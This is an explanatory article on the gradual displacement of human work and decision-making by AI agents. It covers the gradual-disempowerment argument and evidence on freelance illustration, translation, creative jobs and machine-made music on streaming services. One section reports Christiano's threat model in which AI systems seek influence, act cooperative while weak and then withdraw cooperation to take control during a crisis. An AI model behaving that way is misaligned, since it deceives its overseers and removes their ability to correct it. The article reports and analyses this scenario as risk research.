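# Gradual Displacement of Human Work and Decision-Making by AI Agents

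## The idea of gradual displacement and where it comes from

Gradual displacement is a scenario in which AI systems replace people first in creative work, then in most other paid work and finally in decision-making, until people no longer steer the economy, culture or the state. This could happen through many small replacements that nobody coordinates, without a machine rebellion or a single moment when control changes hands. Researchers usually call the end point, a lasting loss of human influence, gradual disempowerment. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), though other writers had described parts of the idea for years.

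CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, explains gradual displacement with an invented manufacturer, Hammer Co., which employs factory workers, managers, accountants and a sales team. A technology company starts selling robots that make hammers faster than any worker, and AI software that runs the office for far less than the office staff cost. The owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. But a competitor buys the machines, and most customers want the cheapest hammer regardless of who made it, so Hammer Co. must do the same or close.

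Firms have begun to describe their layoffs in similar terms. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Block as an example, along with Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. A chief executive's explanation of his own layoffs is weak evidence of their cause, since investors would rather hear about AI than about overhiring. The paper's model does not depend on such announcements.

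The argument starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose a task costs 100 dollars in wages and 30 dollars with AI, so a firm saves 70 dollars by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30 dollars of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the missing 70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 35 dollars in sales. If it has seven equal firms, the firm that automated loses 5 dollars and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm deciding alone weighs a saving of 70 dollars against a loss of 5, while seven firms deciding together would weigh 70 against 35. Each further task is harder to automate, so automation stops at some point in either case, but it goes further when firms decide separately. The extra share of tasks they automate is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the sales lost per automated task, N is the number of firms and k is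 the rate at which tasks get harder to automate. This share grows with the number of competitors and is zero for a monopolist.

In this model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. Hammer Co. would gain from the robots even if its competitor held back, so if hammer makers agreed to keep their staff, each would have a reason to break the agreement. The result assumes that displaced workers do not soon earn as much elsewhere. If they did, ℓ would be zero and so would the excess. In earlier waves of automation, new kinds of work absorbed most displaced workers, and much of the dispute about the scenario is about whether that can happen again with AI.

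### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without instruction at each step. For example, an agent told to find new shops for a company's hammers might search for shops, write to them, negotiate and book the freight, whereas software that only drafts an advertisement on request is not an agent. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026), the best agent matched a paid professional on 15.8% of commissioned freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 2.5%. Agents did worse on open-ended work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended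 AI research* (2026), they had six days and thousands of dollars to answer two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers.

Substitution happens when AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation when AI helps a person who still does the task. People are displaced when they lose a role, income or influence to AI. Substitution doesn't always displace people, since Hammer Co.'s bookkeeper, for example, can hand the invoices to software and spend the time saved chasing late payers. Augmentation can also displace people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Devin, a coding agent that lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five. Unless demand for software grows to match, four engineers will need other work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that workers will probably compete with such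 human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If the teams win on speed but their output reflects human values less faithfully than unaided work would, important work could drift away from what people care about even while people still do it with AI's help.

The end state can be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. They may live on dividends or a basic income while AI agents make most economic decisions and more and more output goes to computing infrastructure that serves no human want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to make and circulate more elaborate traditional art than before but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the systems they live under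 or meet even their basic needs, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

Writers disagree about how bad relative disempowerment would be. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Gradual disempowerment* that a happy society managed by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, but Kulveit and colleagues consider even a comfortable loss of control an enormous loss of human potential.

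### How it differs from a sudden takeover

Gradual displacement could happen even if every AI agent does exactly what its owner asks, as Hammer Co.'s robots do. It requires neither the unintended goals nor the rapid jump in abilities that usually feature in the better-known story of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful system hides its aims until it is strong enough to seize control before anyone can respond. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks what robots can do, told CBS News that AI could end up in control of the world simply by continuing its assigned job of automating everything. Because obedient systems could still cause displacement, Kulveit and colleagues hold that methods for making each AI system follow its designers' intentions, the focus of most AI safety research, cannot solve the problem alone.

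80,000 Hours describes what the later stages might look like inside an institution. A corporate board overrules its AI system's strategy and the share price falls, because the rejected strategy was better. Officials want to change how a public service runs but no longer understand its software well enough to do so. The board and the officials keep their formal authority, but using it has become too expensive or too difficult.

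### From the ascended economy to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues trace the worry back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the slow erosion of humanity's core values by evolutionary pressure among the risks to humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander described a corporate version of the idea in 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor with an optimisation program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm, and each step raises profit. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into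 lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, so output keeps growing even though no person wants what is produced.

Alexander saw a problem with his own story. The first companies exist to sell to people, and later ones to sell to those companies, so a closed loop could form only by accident, as when a steel-mining company and a maker of mining robots trade only with each other. He thought that small distortions at each of a hundred layers between a mine and a shopper might add up to a large one. Still, he did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent system would emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. So far, events have gone against that prediction, since companies such as Salesforce have put agents to work while the laboratories are still building stronger ones.

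In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and much worse at pursuing the things those numbers stand for. Reported crime falls when the police prevent crime, but it also falls when they discourage complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error will adopt whichever works better. For a while, people notice the gap and correct the measure. As the systems become too complex for people to understand, machines that pursue some other measurable target take over the correcting. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also described a "bang", in which training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems make themselves useful while they are weak, then stop cooperating during a war or a cyberattack, when people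 can no longer recover.

The gradual failure Christiano described might not last long. In the discussion under his post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would not realize such scenarios end with AI systems controlling armed force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things went wrong, and that the slow part could look brief to an onlooker. He had focused on it because it contains the last moments when people could still change the outcome. Shulman doubted that there would be much of a slow part at all. He argued that if AI systems are fairly trustworthy, people will use them to undo the damage, and if people have lost the power to undo it, they will go on to lose nearly everything. A gradual scenario can therefore turn into a sudden one, and the two differ more in how people lose control than in the final outcome.

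Kulveit and colleagues moved the explanation from the goals of AI systems to the needs of institutions. Companies, cultures and governments treat people tolerably well, on their account, largely because they cannot function without them, and AI removes the need. A shorter version, *Position* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, in July 2025. Their argument consists of six claims:

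1. Economies, governments and other large social systems respond to what people do and at present give people broadly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: explicit control, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without human work and cooperation.
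3. As these systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both safeguards weaken, and the results can drift from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a drift in one can worsen the drift in the rest, as when corporate wealth buys favourable regulation.
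6. If the drift goes far enough, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on claim 3, which is also the hardest to test. States that live on oil revenue and tend to neglect their citizens are a partial precedent for a government that does not need its people, but no economy has ever run without workers. Claim 1 is more modest than it may sound, since the authors grant that present institutions often fail people and may be unjust.

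In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in the account makes the situation worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance to change this course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people would not notice and stop the process, and argue that the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion. The disagreement is over whether opposition grows faster than the influence of those who gain.

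### The links in the sequence

Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy, culture and the state side by side and put none of them first. A prediction that displacement will start with creative work and end with lost political power therefore goes further than the six claims. For the whole sequence to happen, AI must replace people who write, draw and compose for pay, and then most other workers. Wages must then fall, since people who move into equally good jobs keep their income and the influence that comes with it. Decisions about money, staff and public policy must pass from people to agents, and people must lose the political leverage that their work, taxes and military service gave them, without anything reversing the change.

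Some of these links can break while others hold. A business owner can let agents choose suppliers and set prices while every worker keeps a job, so decisions may shift to agents well before wages fall. People's political leverage depends more closely on pay, because a government that relies on income tax needs people who earn an income.

The reversal condition separates disempowerment from ordinary delegation, in which people hand over decisions but can still change the instructions or take the job back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. Hammer Co. could in principle rehire its staff, but its competitor's hammers would still be cheaper, and after enough years the owner might find few people who still know how to make a hammer. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at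 the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then have nobody to turn to when the machines go wrong.

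## How AI takes over commissioned creative work

A commission is an order for a new piece of creative work, such as an illustration, a translation, a jingle or advertising copy. Clients often buy such work one piece at a time, from people they never meet, and they can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. AI can therefore change this market faster than it changes employees' jobs, which bundle many tasks under one contract.

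### The steps of a commission

Suppose Hammer Co. wants a drawing for the box of its new hammer. It writes a brief stating what the picture should show, the deadline and the fee. The illustrator sends a few rough sketches, the company picks one and asks for changes, and the illustrator draws the finished picture. Hammer Co. usually buys only a licence to use the picture in certain places for a certain time. The design firm ZURB advises clients to name the channels, territories and duration in the brief, because an illustrator who priced a picture for a small campaign has charged too little if the client later uses it worldwide.

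AI affects the sketches most. Hammer Co. can type its brief into an image generator and get fifty rough pictures within an hour, and the bad ones cost it almost nothing. Changes are also easy if the company just wants something different. Getting one exact thing takes more care, because somebody has to check that the hammer in the picture matches the one the company sells. Producing a complete, usable result is harder still, and even the best agent in the Center for AI Safety's test fell short of a professional on most freelance projects.

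A person still chooses among the fifty pictures and is responsible for the result. An illustrator can promise in a contract that the picture doesn't copy anyone else's work. Copyright is another reason to keep a person involved, because a client may be unable to claim it for a picture that no human made.

Translation has no sketch stage, so the software produces a complete draft and the translator corrects it, which the trade calls post-editing. In a 2025 survey of the European language industry, discussed by the trade association ELIA (2025), most respondents blamed AI and machine translation for lower rates and poorer quality. Clients who need a jingle or a product description may generate it themselves instead of commissioning anyone. Political parties in Malaysia's Johor state election made their own campaign songs with a free music generator, according to The Straits Times' *Hired to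 draw, told to prompt*.

The same article describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old graphic design graduate who joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator in 2025. The publisher had her type instructions into an image generator and work on the output. "I was hired as an illustrator, but I ended up becoming a prompt editor," she said. Employment statistics would not have recorded a loss because she still had a job, but AI had taken over the part of the work she had trained for. Freelancers can lose part of a commission in the same way. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a call for evidence from British illustrators, reports that some members already see changed briefs, reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI-generated images in the commissioning process.

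### Why routine work goes first

Someone who orders a product description wants accurate text by Friday and doesn't care who wrote it. The job is short, the client can check the result in a minute, and an average result will do. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues found in *Winners and losers of generative AI* that after ChatGPT's release, demand for writing, translation and other work that AI can do fell most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

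Some buyers pay partly for who made the work. A reader who likes a novelist wants that novelist's next book, and many people who order a drawing from an artist online want to know that the artist drew it. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of communities that trade in such drawings, describes buyers as paying for both an image and an assurance of the artist's skill, which artists support with sketches, unfinished versions or demonstrations. Darren Di Lieto, who runs a survey of illustrators, said in The Daily Cartoonist (2025) that children's publishing still looked strong and many artists still took private commissions. Moses also benefited from this demand. After her Instagram post about the textbook job drew seven million views, clients in the United States hired her to illustrate a storybook and design characters for a theme park.

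A good reputation on a freelance marketplace has given no such protection. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou report that freelancers with the best records lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. They suggest that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work of nearly the same quality, so clients no longer pay extra for the best. Readers value a novelist's name for more than an assurance of quality, but novelists are worried too. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey in which 39% of published British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 51% thought it likely to replace their work entirely. Large numbers of machine-written books can reduce a novelist's sales even if readers like the novels as much as before.

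Live performance is the least affected because the audience pays to be in the room with the performer. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, the economist Christos Makridis scores artistic occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly do or assist with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, special-effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

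Performers lose this protection when their work reaches the audience as a recording. Voice Guild Malaysia, which represents 154 voice-over artists, told The Straits Times that AI had taken as much as 30% of their jobs, and English-language artists reported a decline of more than 50%. One artist who also works in Malay said demand for Malay work had not fallen in the same way, because AI models still confused Malay with Indonesian and handled Malay dialects poorly. Malay-language work will probably lose this advantage once the models improve.

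### What happened on freelance marketplaces

Freelance marketplaces offer the best evidence on commissions, because they record what clients asked for before and after a new AI tool appeared. Most of the studies use a difference-in-differences method. Researchers compare the change in work that AI can do with the change in work that it can't, and attribute the difference to AI. This rules out causes that affect both kinds of work equally, such as a recession.

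*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) applied this method to a leading platform. The data covered 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate had fallen by 21% relative to jobs that depend on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. Both figures are relative, so the estimate would be 21% if writing posts fell from 100 to 79 a month while manual posts stayed at 100, or if writing posts rose from 100 to 158 while manual posts doubled to 200. The automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, but freelancers faced more competition for them.

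Hui, Reshef and Zhou found smaller effects on Upwork, a marketplace where clients post projects and freelancers bid for them. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in occupations such as copyediting won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. The effect on image work was the same size after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. Part of the gap between the two papers may arise because one counts clients' posts and the other counts freelancers' contracts. Many posts never lead to a contract, so posts can fall a long way before the average freelancer's contracts do. The Upwork data end six to eight months after each release, when the losses were still growing.

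The evidence is less consistent for images than for text. The review *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of Upwork that found fewer jobs in text and code but no fall in image work, presumably because image generators were still very limited.

Teutloff and colleagues sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and classed each group as replaceable by AI, complementary to it or unaffected. Demand for replaceable skills, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the level expected from earlier trends. Total demand on the platform still rose, with requests for machine-learning programming growing by 24% and requests for AI chatbots nearly tripling. But a translator cannot easily become a chatbot developer, and demand for novices generally declined even in the complementary fields.

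Firms' spending shows a larger shift over a longer period. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens of the payments company Ramp followed firms that had paid for freelancers on online marketplaces in early 2022. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half spent nothing there. The marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers.

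The three-cent figure probably overstates how cheap the replacement was. If a firm dropped a project altogether, or gave it to an employee, the calculation counts the money as replaced by AI. Stevens also chose firms because they were buying freelance work in 2022, and some would have stopped buying it anyway. The heaviest users had unusually high freelance spending in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so part of the later drop in spending may be a return to normal. His data also cover programming and other work besides creative commissions.

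The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies have an interest in the results. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Content writing made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3% of Upwork posts in early 2026. Posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace. Art and illustration's share fell slightly in the year to mid-2026.

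Chin and colleagues think that people now draft blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions themselves but still pay freelancers for finished production. This explanation fits 43 of the 63 kinds of work they compared. Of the other 20, 14 lost share on Upwork even though people use ChatGPT for them relatively little, so something other than ChatGPT must also be changing what clients buy. Job posts that asked for AI skills or tools offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. Freelancers who can deliver a whole project with AI may be earning more, while those who sell single drafts may be earning less.

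### Jobs and earnings in the United States

Most jobs in creative industries are not on marketplaces, so marketplace data cannot show how many have been lost. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), the economics writer Joseph Politano found that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 payroll jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Before this, media employment had fallen this hard for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector, and written publishing lost more than 70,000, while in-person entertainment kept growing.

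Politano considers the contrast between digital and in-person work perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence, but several other causes would produce the same contrast. Studios have merged and moved production abroad. Hollywood has struggled with the transition to streaming, and viewers have moved from films and television series to social media creators. None of these changes takes audiences away from concert halls. Newspapers and magazines had also been losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT. These explanations fit broadcasting and graphic design less well, since both were fairly stable until recently.

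Film lost the most jobs, but its losses are the hardest to attribute to AI. AI could write an article long before it could make a watchable scene, and demand for video work on Upwork grew relative to other work for much of the time that film was losing jobs. Offshoring, mergers and the end of the streaming boom probably explain more of the loss in film than in writing or design. Politano does not estimate AI's share of the losses. He notes that media firms say little about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights.

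Makridis reached a less alarming conclusion in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, using data from 2017 to 2024. He used the exposure scores to test whether pay and employment had worsened more for highly exposed artists, such as composers, than for less exposed ones, such as dancers. Payroll statistics from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed no clear difference in earnings. In the Census Bureau's household survey, which includes freelancers, the more exposed artists earned slightly more in 2023, and the gain shrank somewhat in 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly and stayed high. If hours rise while earnings barely change, hourly pay falls. Makridis also considers another explanation, that artists may be experimenting with new tools before the benefits reach their pay.

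Makridis also drew on Gallup surveys of workers, in which artists reported using AI mostly for ideas, drafts and small tasks. This suggests it was speeding up the early steps of their work more than replacing the finished product. His employment results were less reassuring, as some of the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, though the estimates changed with the method. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, he warns against taking the absence of an earnings collapse as proof that artists are safe, since firms can cut hiring and contracts before they cut pay.

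Politano and Makridis can both be right. Makridis's data stop at the end of 2024, and at a loss of about 50,000 jobs a year, more than a third of the losses Politano counted came later. The different periods can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because much of the loss came before 2025. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) found that employment in US information industries that rely on copyright declined relative to other industries between late 2022 and 2024.

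The two also measure different things. Suppose a studio employs ten concept artists at $70,000 each and dismisses four. Employment falls by 40%, but the average pay of the remaining artists doesn't change. If the four go freelance, they leave the payroll figures but remain artists in the household survey. Politano's totals also include a studio's accountants and electricians, whom Makridis does not study. Because Makridis compares artists with other artists, his method would miss any cause that hurt them all equally, including a studio merger or a general effect of AI.

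Adobe (2026), which sells AI tools to designers, reported that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. Postings can rise while total employment falls, and seven months is a short period, so part of the rise may be seasonal.

### Evidence from Malaysia and from surveys

Calvin Cheng's *New AI technologies and employment outcomes in Malaysia* (ISIS Malaysia, 2026) looks for AI's effect on dismissals by using social security records to compare monthly job losses across occupations from 2023 to 2025. It counts only job losses initiated by employers and excludes business closures. The average occupation lost 1.15 jobs per 1,000 workers a month, and the occupations most exposed to AI lost about 69% more. The rate was about 1.5 times the average in occupations where people use AI mainly to do whole tasks, and below average in those where AI mainly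 assists a person.

When Cheng gave larger occupations more weight, the 69% shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. The result therefore comes mainly from small occupations, and the average Malaysian worker may not have been affected. The analysis is descriptive, so other factors could explain part of the link, although it held when he left out the technology sector or the months after the American tariffs of April 2025. The records don't cover freelancers, who do much commissioned work.

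The Straits Times reported 1,087 job losses between 2022 and 2025 for every 1,000 workers in a group that combines creative work with advertising, marketing and public relations. The count includes people who lost more than one job, so it doesn't mean that everyone in the group lost one. The rate may also be too high if it is based on the size of each occupation in 2021, as Cheng's rates are, because a field that has doubled since then would show twice its true rate.

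Surveys of artists and writers give higher numbers but weaker evidence. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58% of about 600 respondents to a survey by the British Association of Photographers said they had lost work to AI. The same respondents said their income had risen 10% in a year. Both could be true if photographers lose small jobs and keep the better-paid ones, or if those who gave up had already left the association. The Daily Cartoonist reported a similar split among illustrators, with median earnings rising for full-timers in the United States and Britain and earnings shrinking for part-timers.

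In January 2026 five British creators' organisations published *Brave New World?*, a report calling for regulation of AI. According to Publishers Weekly, 86% of the authors surveyed said AI had already reduced their earnings, and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. The report also says that 36% of literary translators and 26% of illustrators had lost commissions, but these figures match a 2024 survey of 787 Society of Authors members reported by The Bookseller, so they are weak evidence about 2026. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such surveys, and an author who loses commissions can only guess why.

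The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025) reports on a Belgian survey of 114 translators who belong to a professional federation. Between 2023 and 2024, turnover fell for just over a third of them, rose for just under a third, and did not change for the rest. The federation attributed the declines partly to clients switching to AI. However, 85% of the translators used AI themselves, which may help some of them take on more work.

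### The loss of entry-level work

Beginners in creative trades have traditionally learned by doing the tasks that AI now does most cheaply. The *AI & Creativity Report 2026* from D&AD, a British organisation that gives awards for design and advertising, draws on interviews with 197 creative leaders. According to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, the report argues that repeated work on layouts, first drafts, mock-ups and research builds the instincts a senior designer needs.

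Young people's share of advertising jobs has fallen. Creative Boom cites a census by the IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies, in which people aged 25 and under made up 11.8% of agency staff, down from 17.4% three years earlier. In the United States, people aged 20 to 24 held 10.5% of advertising and public relations jobs in 2019 and 6.5% in 2024. The share of British agencies that had employed a graduate trainee in the previous year fell from 56% to 43.4%, according to Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?*.

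AI is only part of the reason agencies are cutting staff. Just 8% of British agencies blame it directly for their cuts, and D&AD also points to mergers and cost-cutting among the large groups that own many agencies. The American decline is measured from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The IPA's *Supercharging young talent in the AI age* includes a census of more than 14,000 advertising employees, in which junior staff are the least likely to use generative AI regularly, partly because much of their work is still hands-on. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI already does most of what juniors used to do. In the same publication, 47% of employers say they are making graduate recruitment a priority.

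Even so, agencies have a reason to keep hiring fewer beginners. An agency that trains a junior pays for several years of slow work from someone who may then leave for a competitor. If AI can produce the first drafts, the agency saves that cost at once, while the whole industry shares the later shortage of experienced people. Each agency therefore has too little reason to train juniors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a similar incentive problem, in which each firm has too much reason to automate.

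The shortage would affect the steps of a commission that AI leaves to people. Someone has to choose among fifty pictures and notice what is wrong with the best one. Designers have so far learned to do this by making pictures, having them rejected and trying again. D&AD suggests building junior jobs around criticism and cultural knowledge. Its interviews can't show whether people who have never drafted will learn to judge drafts, and agencies that stopped hiring in 2025 may not find out until the early 2030s, when they need those people as seniors.

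## What machine-made works do to cultural markets

AI can reduce the income even of creators who never work on commission. A songwriter who releases her own records has no client who could replace her with a music generator, but machine-made songs compete with hers for people's listening time. On subscription services, the owners of those songs are also paid from the same pool of money as she is.

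Artists competed for attention before AI. Politano describes how file-sharing sites such as Napster made music easy to copy around 2000, after which musicians could no longer charge much for recordings. A month's access to nearly all recorded music now costs what one album did then, and musicians now use recordings to advertise their concerts and merchandise. If AI made recordings worth even less, musicians who can fill a hall could still rely on that income, but most novelists and illustrators have no similar second source of income.

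### How a royalty pool spreads the loss

Spotify pays royalties pro rata rather than a fixed sum per play. A rights holder with 1% of all plays in a country receives 1% of the royalties there, according to Dagens PS's *Svenska artister och AI-fuskare tvingas dela på Spotify-pengar* (2026). If a service has $100 million to share out this way and machine-made tracks take 5% of the plays, their owners receive $5 million and human artists share the other $95 million. The split depends on how often machine-made tracks are played, not on how many are in the catalogue. They could be 90% of uploads and earn nothing if nobody played them, while a few machine-made hits could earn the whole $5 million.

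Human artists lose money even if their listeners stay. If people play human tracks 20 billion times, as before, and machine-made tracks another billion times, perhaps as background noise while they sleep, the service still has $100 million to distribute. Each play is therefore worth slightly less, and human artists lose about $4.8 million. A musician who would have earned $1,000 gets $952 for the same number of plays, and her statement doesn't show why. She would lose less if machine-made music attracted new subscribers, because their fees would enlarge the pool.

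The extra plays can come from bots. In October 2026 a court in Manhattan sentenced Michael Smith to 18 months in prison for using bots to play machine-generated songs, and ordered him to forfeit $8.09 million. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at once. According to Dagens PS, they played his music 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023, nearly nine times the prosecutors' figure for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. Only $60,000 of the $10 million in the indictment came from Spotify, so the scheme probably depended on services that checked less carefully for bots.

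### Uploads, plays and fraud

The French streaming service Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. In November 2025, it was receiving more than 50,000 such tracks a day, or 34% of new music (Deezer, 2025). By June 2026, the number was nearly 90,000 a day, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) and Gamereactor's *Apple Music wants to "keep music fair" during the time of AI* report some comparable figures from Apple.

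| | Deezer | Apple Music |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of new uploads | over 50% on peak days | over a third |
| AI share of plays | 1–3% | under 0.5% |
| Fraudulent share of all plays | 8% (2025) | under 0.5% |

The two companies may detect fraud differently, so the gap in the last row may not reflect a real difference. Both count only fully generated tracks in the first two rows, which leaves out songs by musicians who used AI for a drum part or a backing vocal.

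Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks again took 1% to 3% of all plays that year, people listening to them may have accounted for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of plays on the service. Most fraudulent plays would still have gone to other music, with AI tracks receiving between a tenth and a third of them.

In the $100 million example, a 3% share would cost human artists $3 million if the service paid for every play. If it refused to pay for the fraudulent 85%, as Deezer does, the cost would be about $450,000. Dagens PS applied Deezer's percentages to the nearly 2 billion kronor that Swedish artists earned from Spotify in 2025, and valued fraudulent plays of AI music at 17 to 51 million kronor. This estimate is probably too high because the calculation assumes that Spotify catches none of those plays.

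Most AI tracks have almost no audience. Apple says that 65% of the AI songs on its service have never been played, according to El Colombiano's *La música con IA no domina*. Since 2024 Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in a year, and tracks that are probably AI-generated are ten times more likely to fall below that threshold, according to Mediasat's *Spotify перестав рекомендувати понад 50 млн неякісних ШІ-треків* (2026). The threshold also excludes human musicians with small audiences, and anyone with enough bots can get past it. Tidal, a smaller service, pays no royalties on fully AI-generated music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

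A few machine-made acts earn real money. Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) cites a report that the ten most popular AI artists on Spotify had together made about $2.4 million. One act, Breaking Rust, topped a Billboard download chart in 2025 and has around 700,000 monthly listeners.

Books and web text are harder to measure. Machine-written web pages are spread across millions of sites, and no single company hosts them all or counts their readers. Amazon sells books by the copy, so a machine-written novel hurts a human novelist only if readers buy it instead of hers or can't find hers. Its subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, pays authors from a shared fund according to pages read, so each page read in a machine-written book reduces other authors' shares there too.

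### Whether people can tell

People are poor at telling machine work from human work, though how poor depends on the test. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 9,000 adults in eight countries heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell the difference. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, the listeners did worse than chance, since about seven in eight people would fail by tossing a coin for each song. This may be because many of them took AI songs for human ones.

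*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) gave people the easier task of judging songs in pairs. Each pair had one song that a user of the music generator Suno had posted on Reddit and one by an independent musician, taken from a 2019 collection that predates such generators. The analysis covers 308 listeners. In random pairs, listeners who picked one of the two as the AI song were right 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the two songs were in the same genre and sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music did better. Someone listening to a playlist has no matching human song for comparison, so the 53% is probably closer to everyday conditions. The Suno songs date from before March 2025, and generators have improved since.

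In the largest test, Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog in 2024, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which were human-made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people and found that the median respondent got 60% right.

### Preferences with and without a label

Respondents to Alexander's test also named a favourite picture, and the two chosen most often were both AI-made. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, compared with 60% among the most positive. Since 52% of the pictures were AI-made, even the hostile group chose them almost as often as they would have by picking at random. The result may not hold for the general public or for typical AI pictures, because the respondents were readers of one blog and the AI pictures came from people who make AI art.

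Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to think humans made the works they like. Respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The data can't show whether people enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, or take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. In an earlier poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 readers rated five AI poems and five human poems before guessing who wrote each. They rated the AI poems higher, and the more they liked a poem, the more likely they were to call it human.

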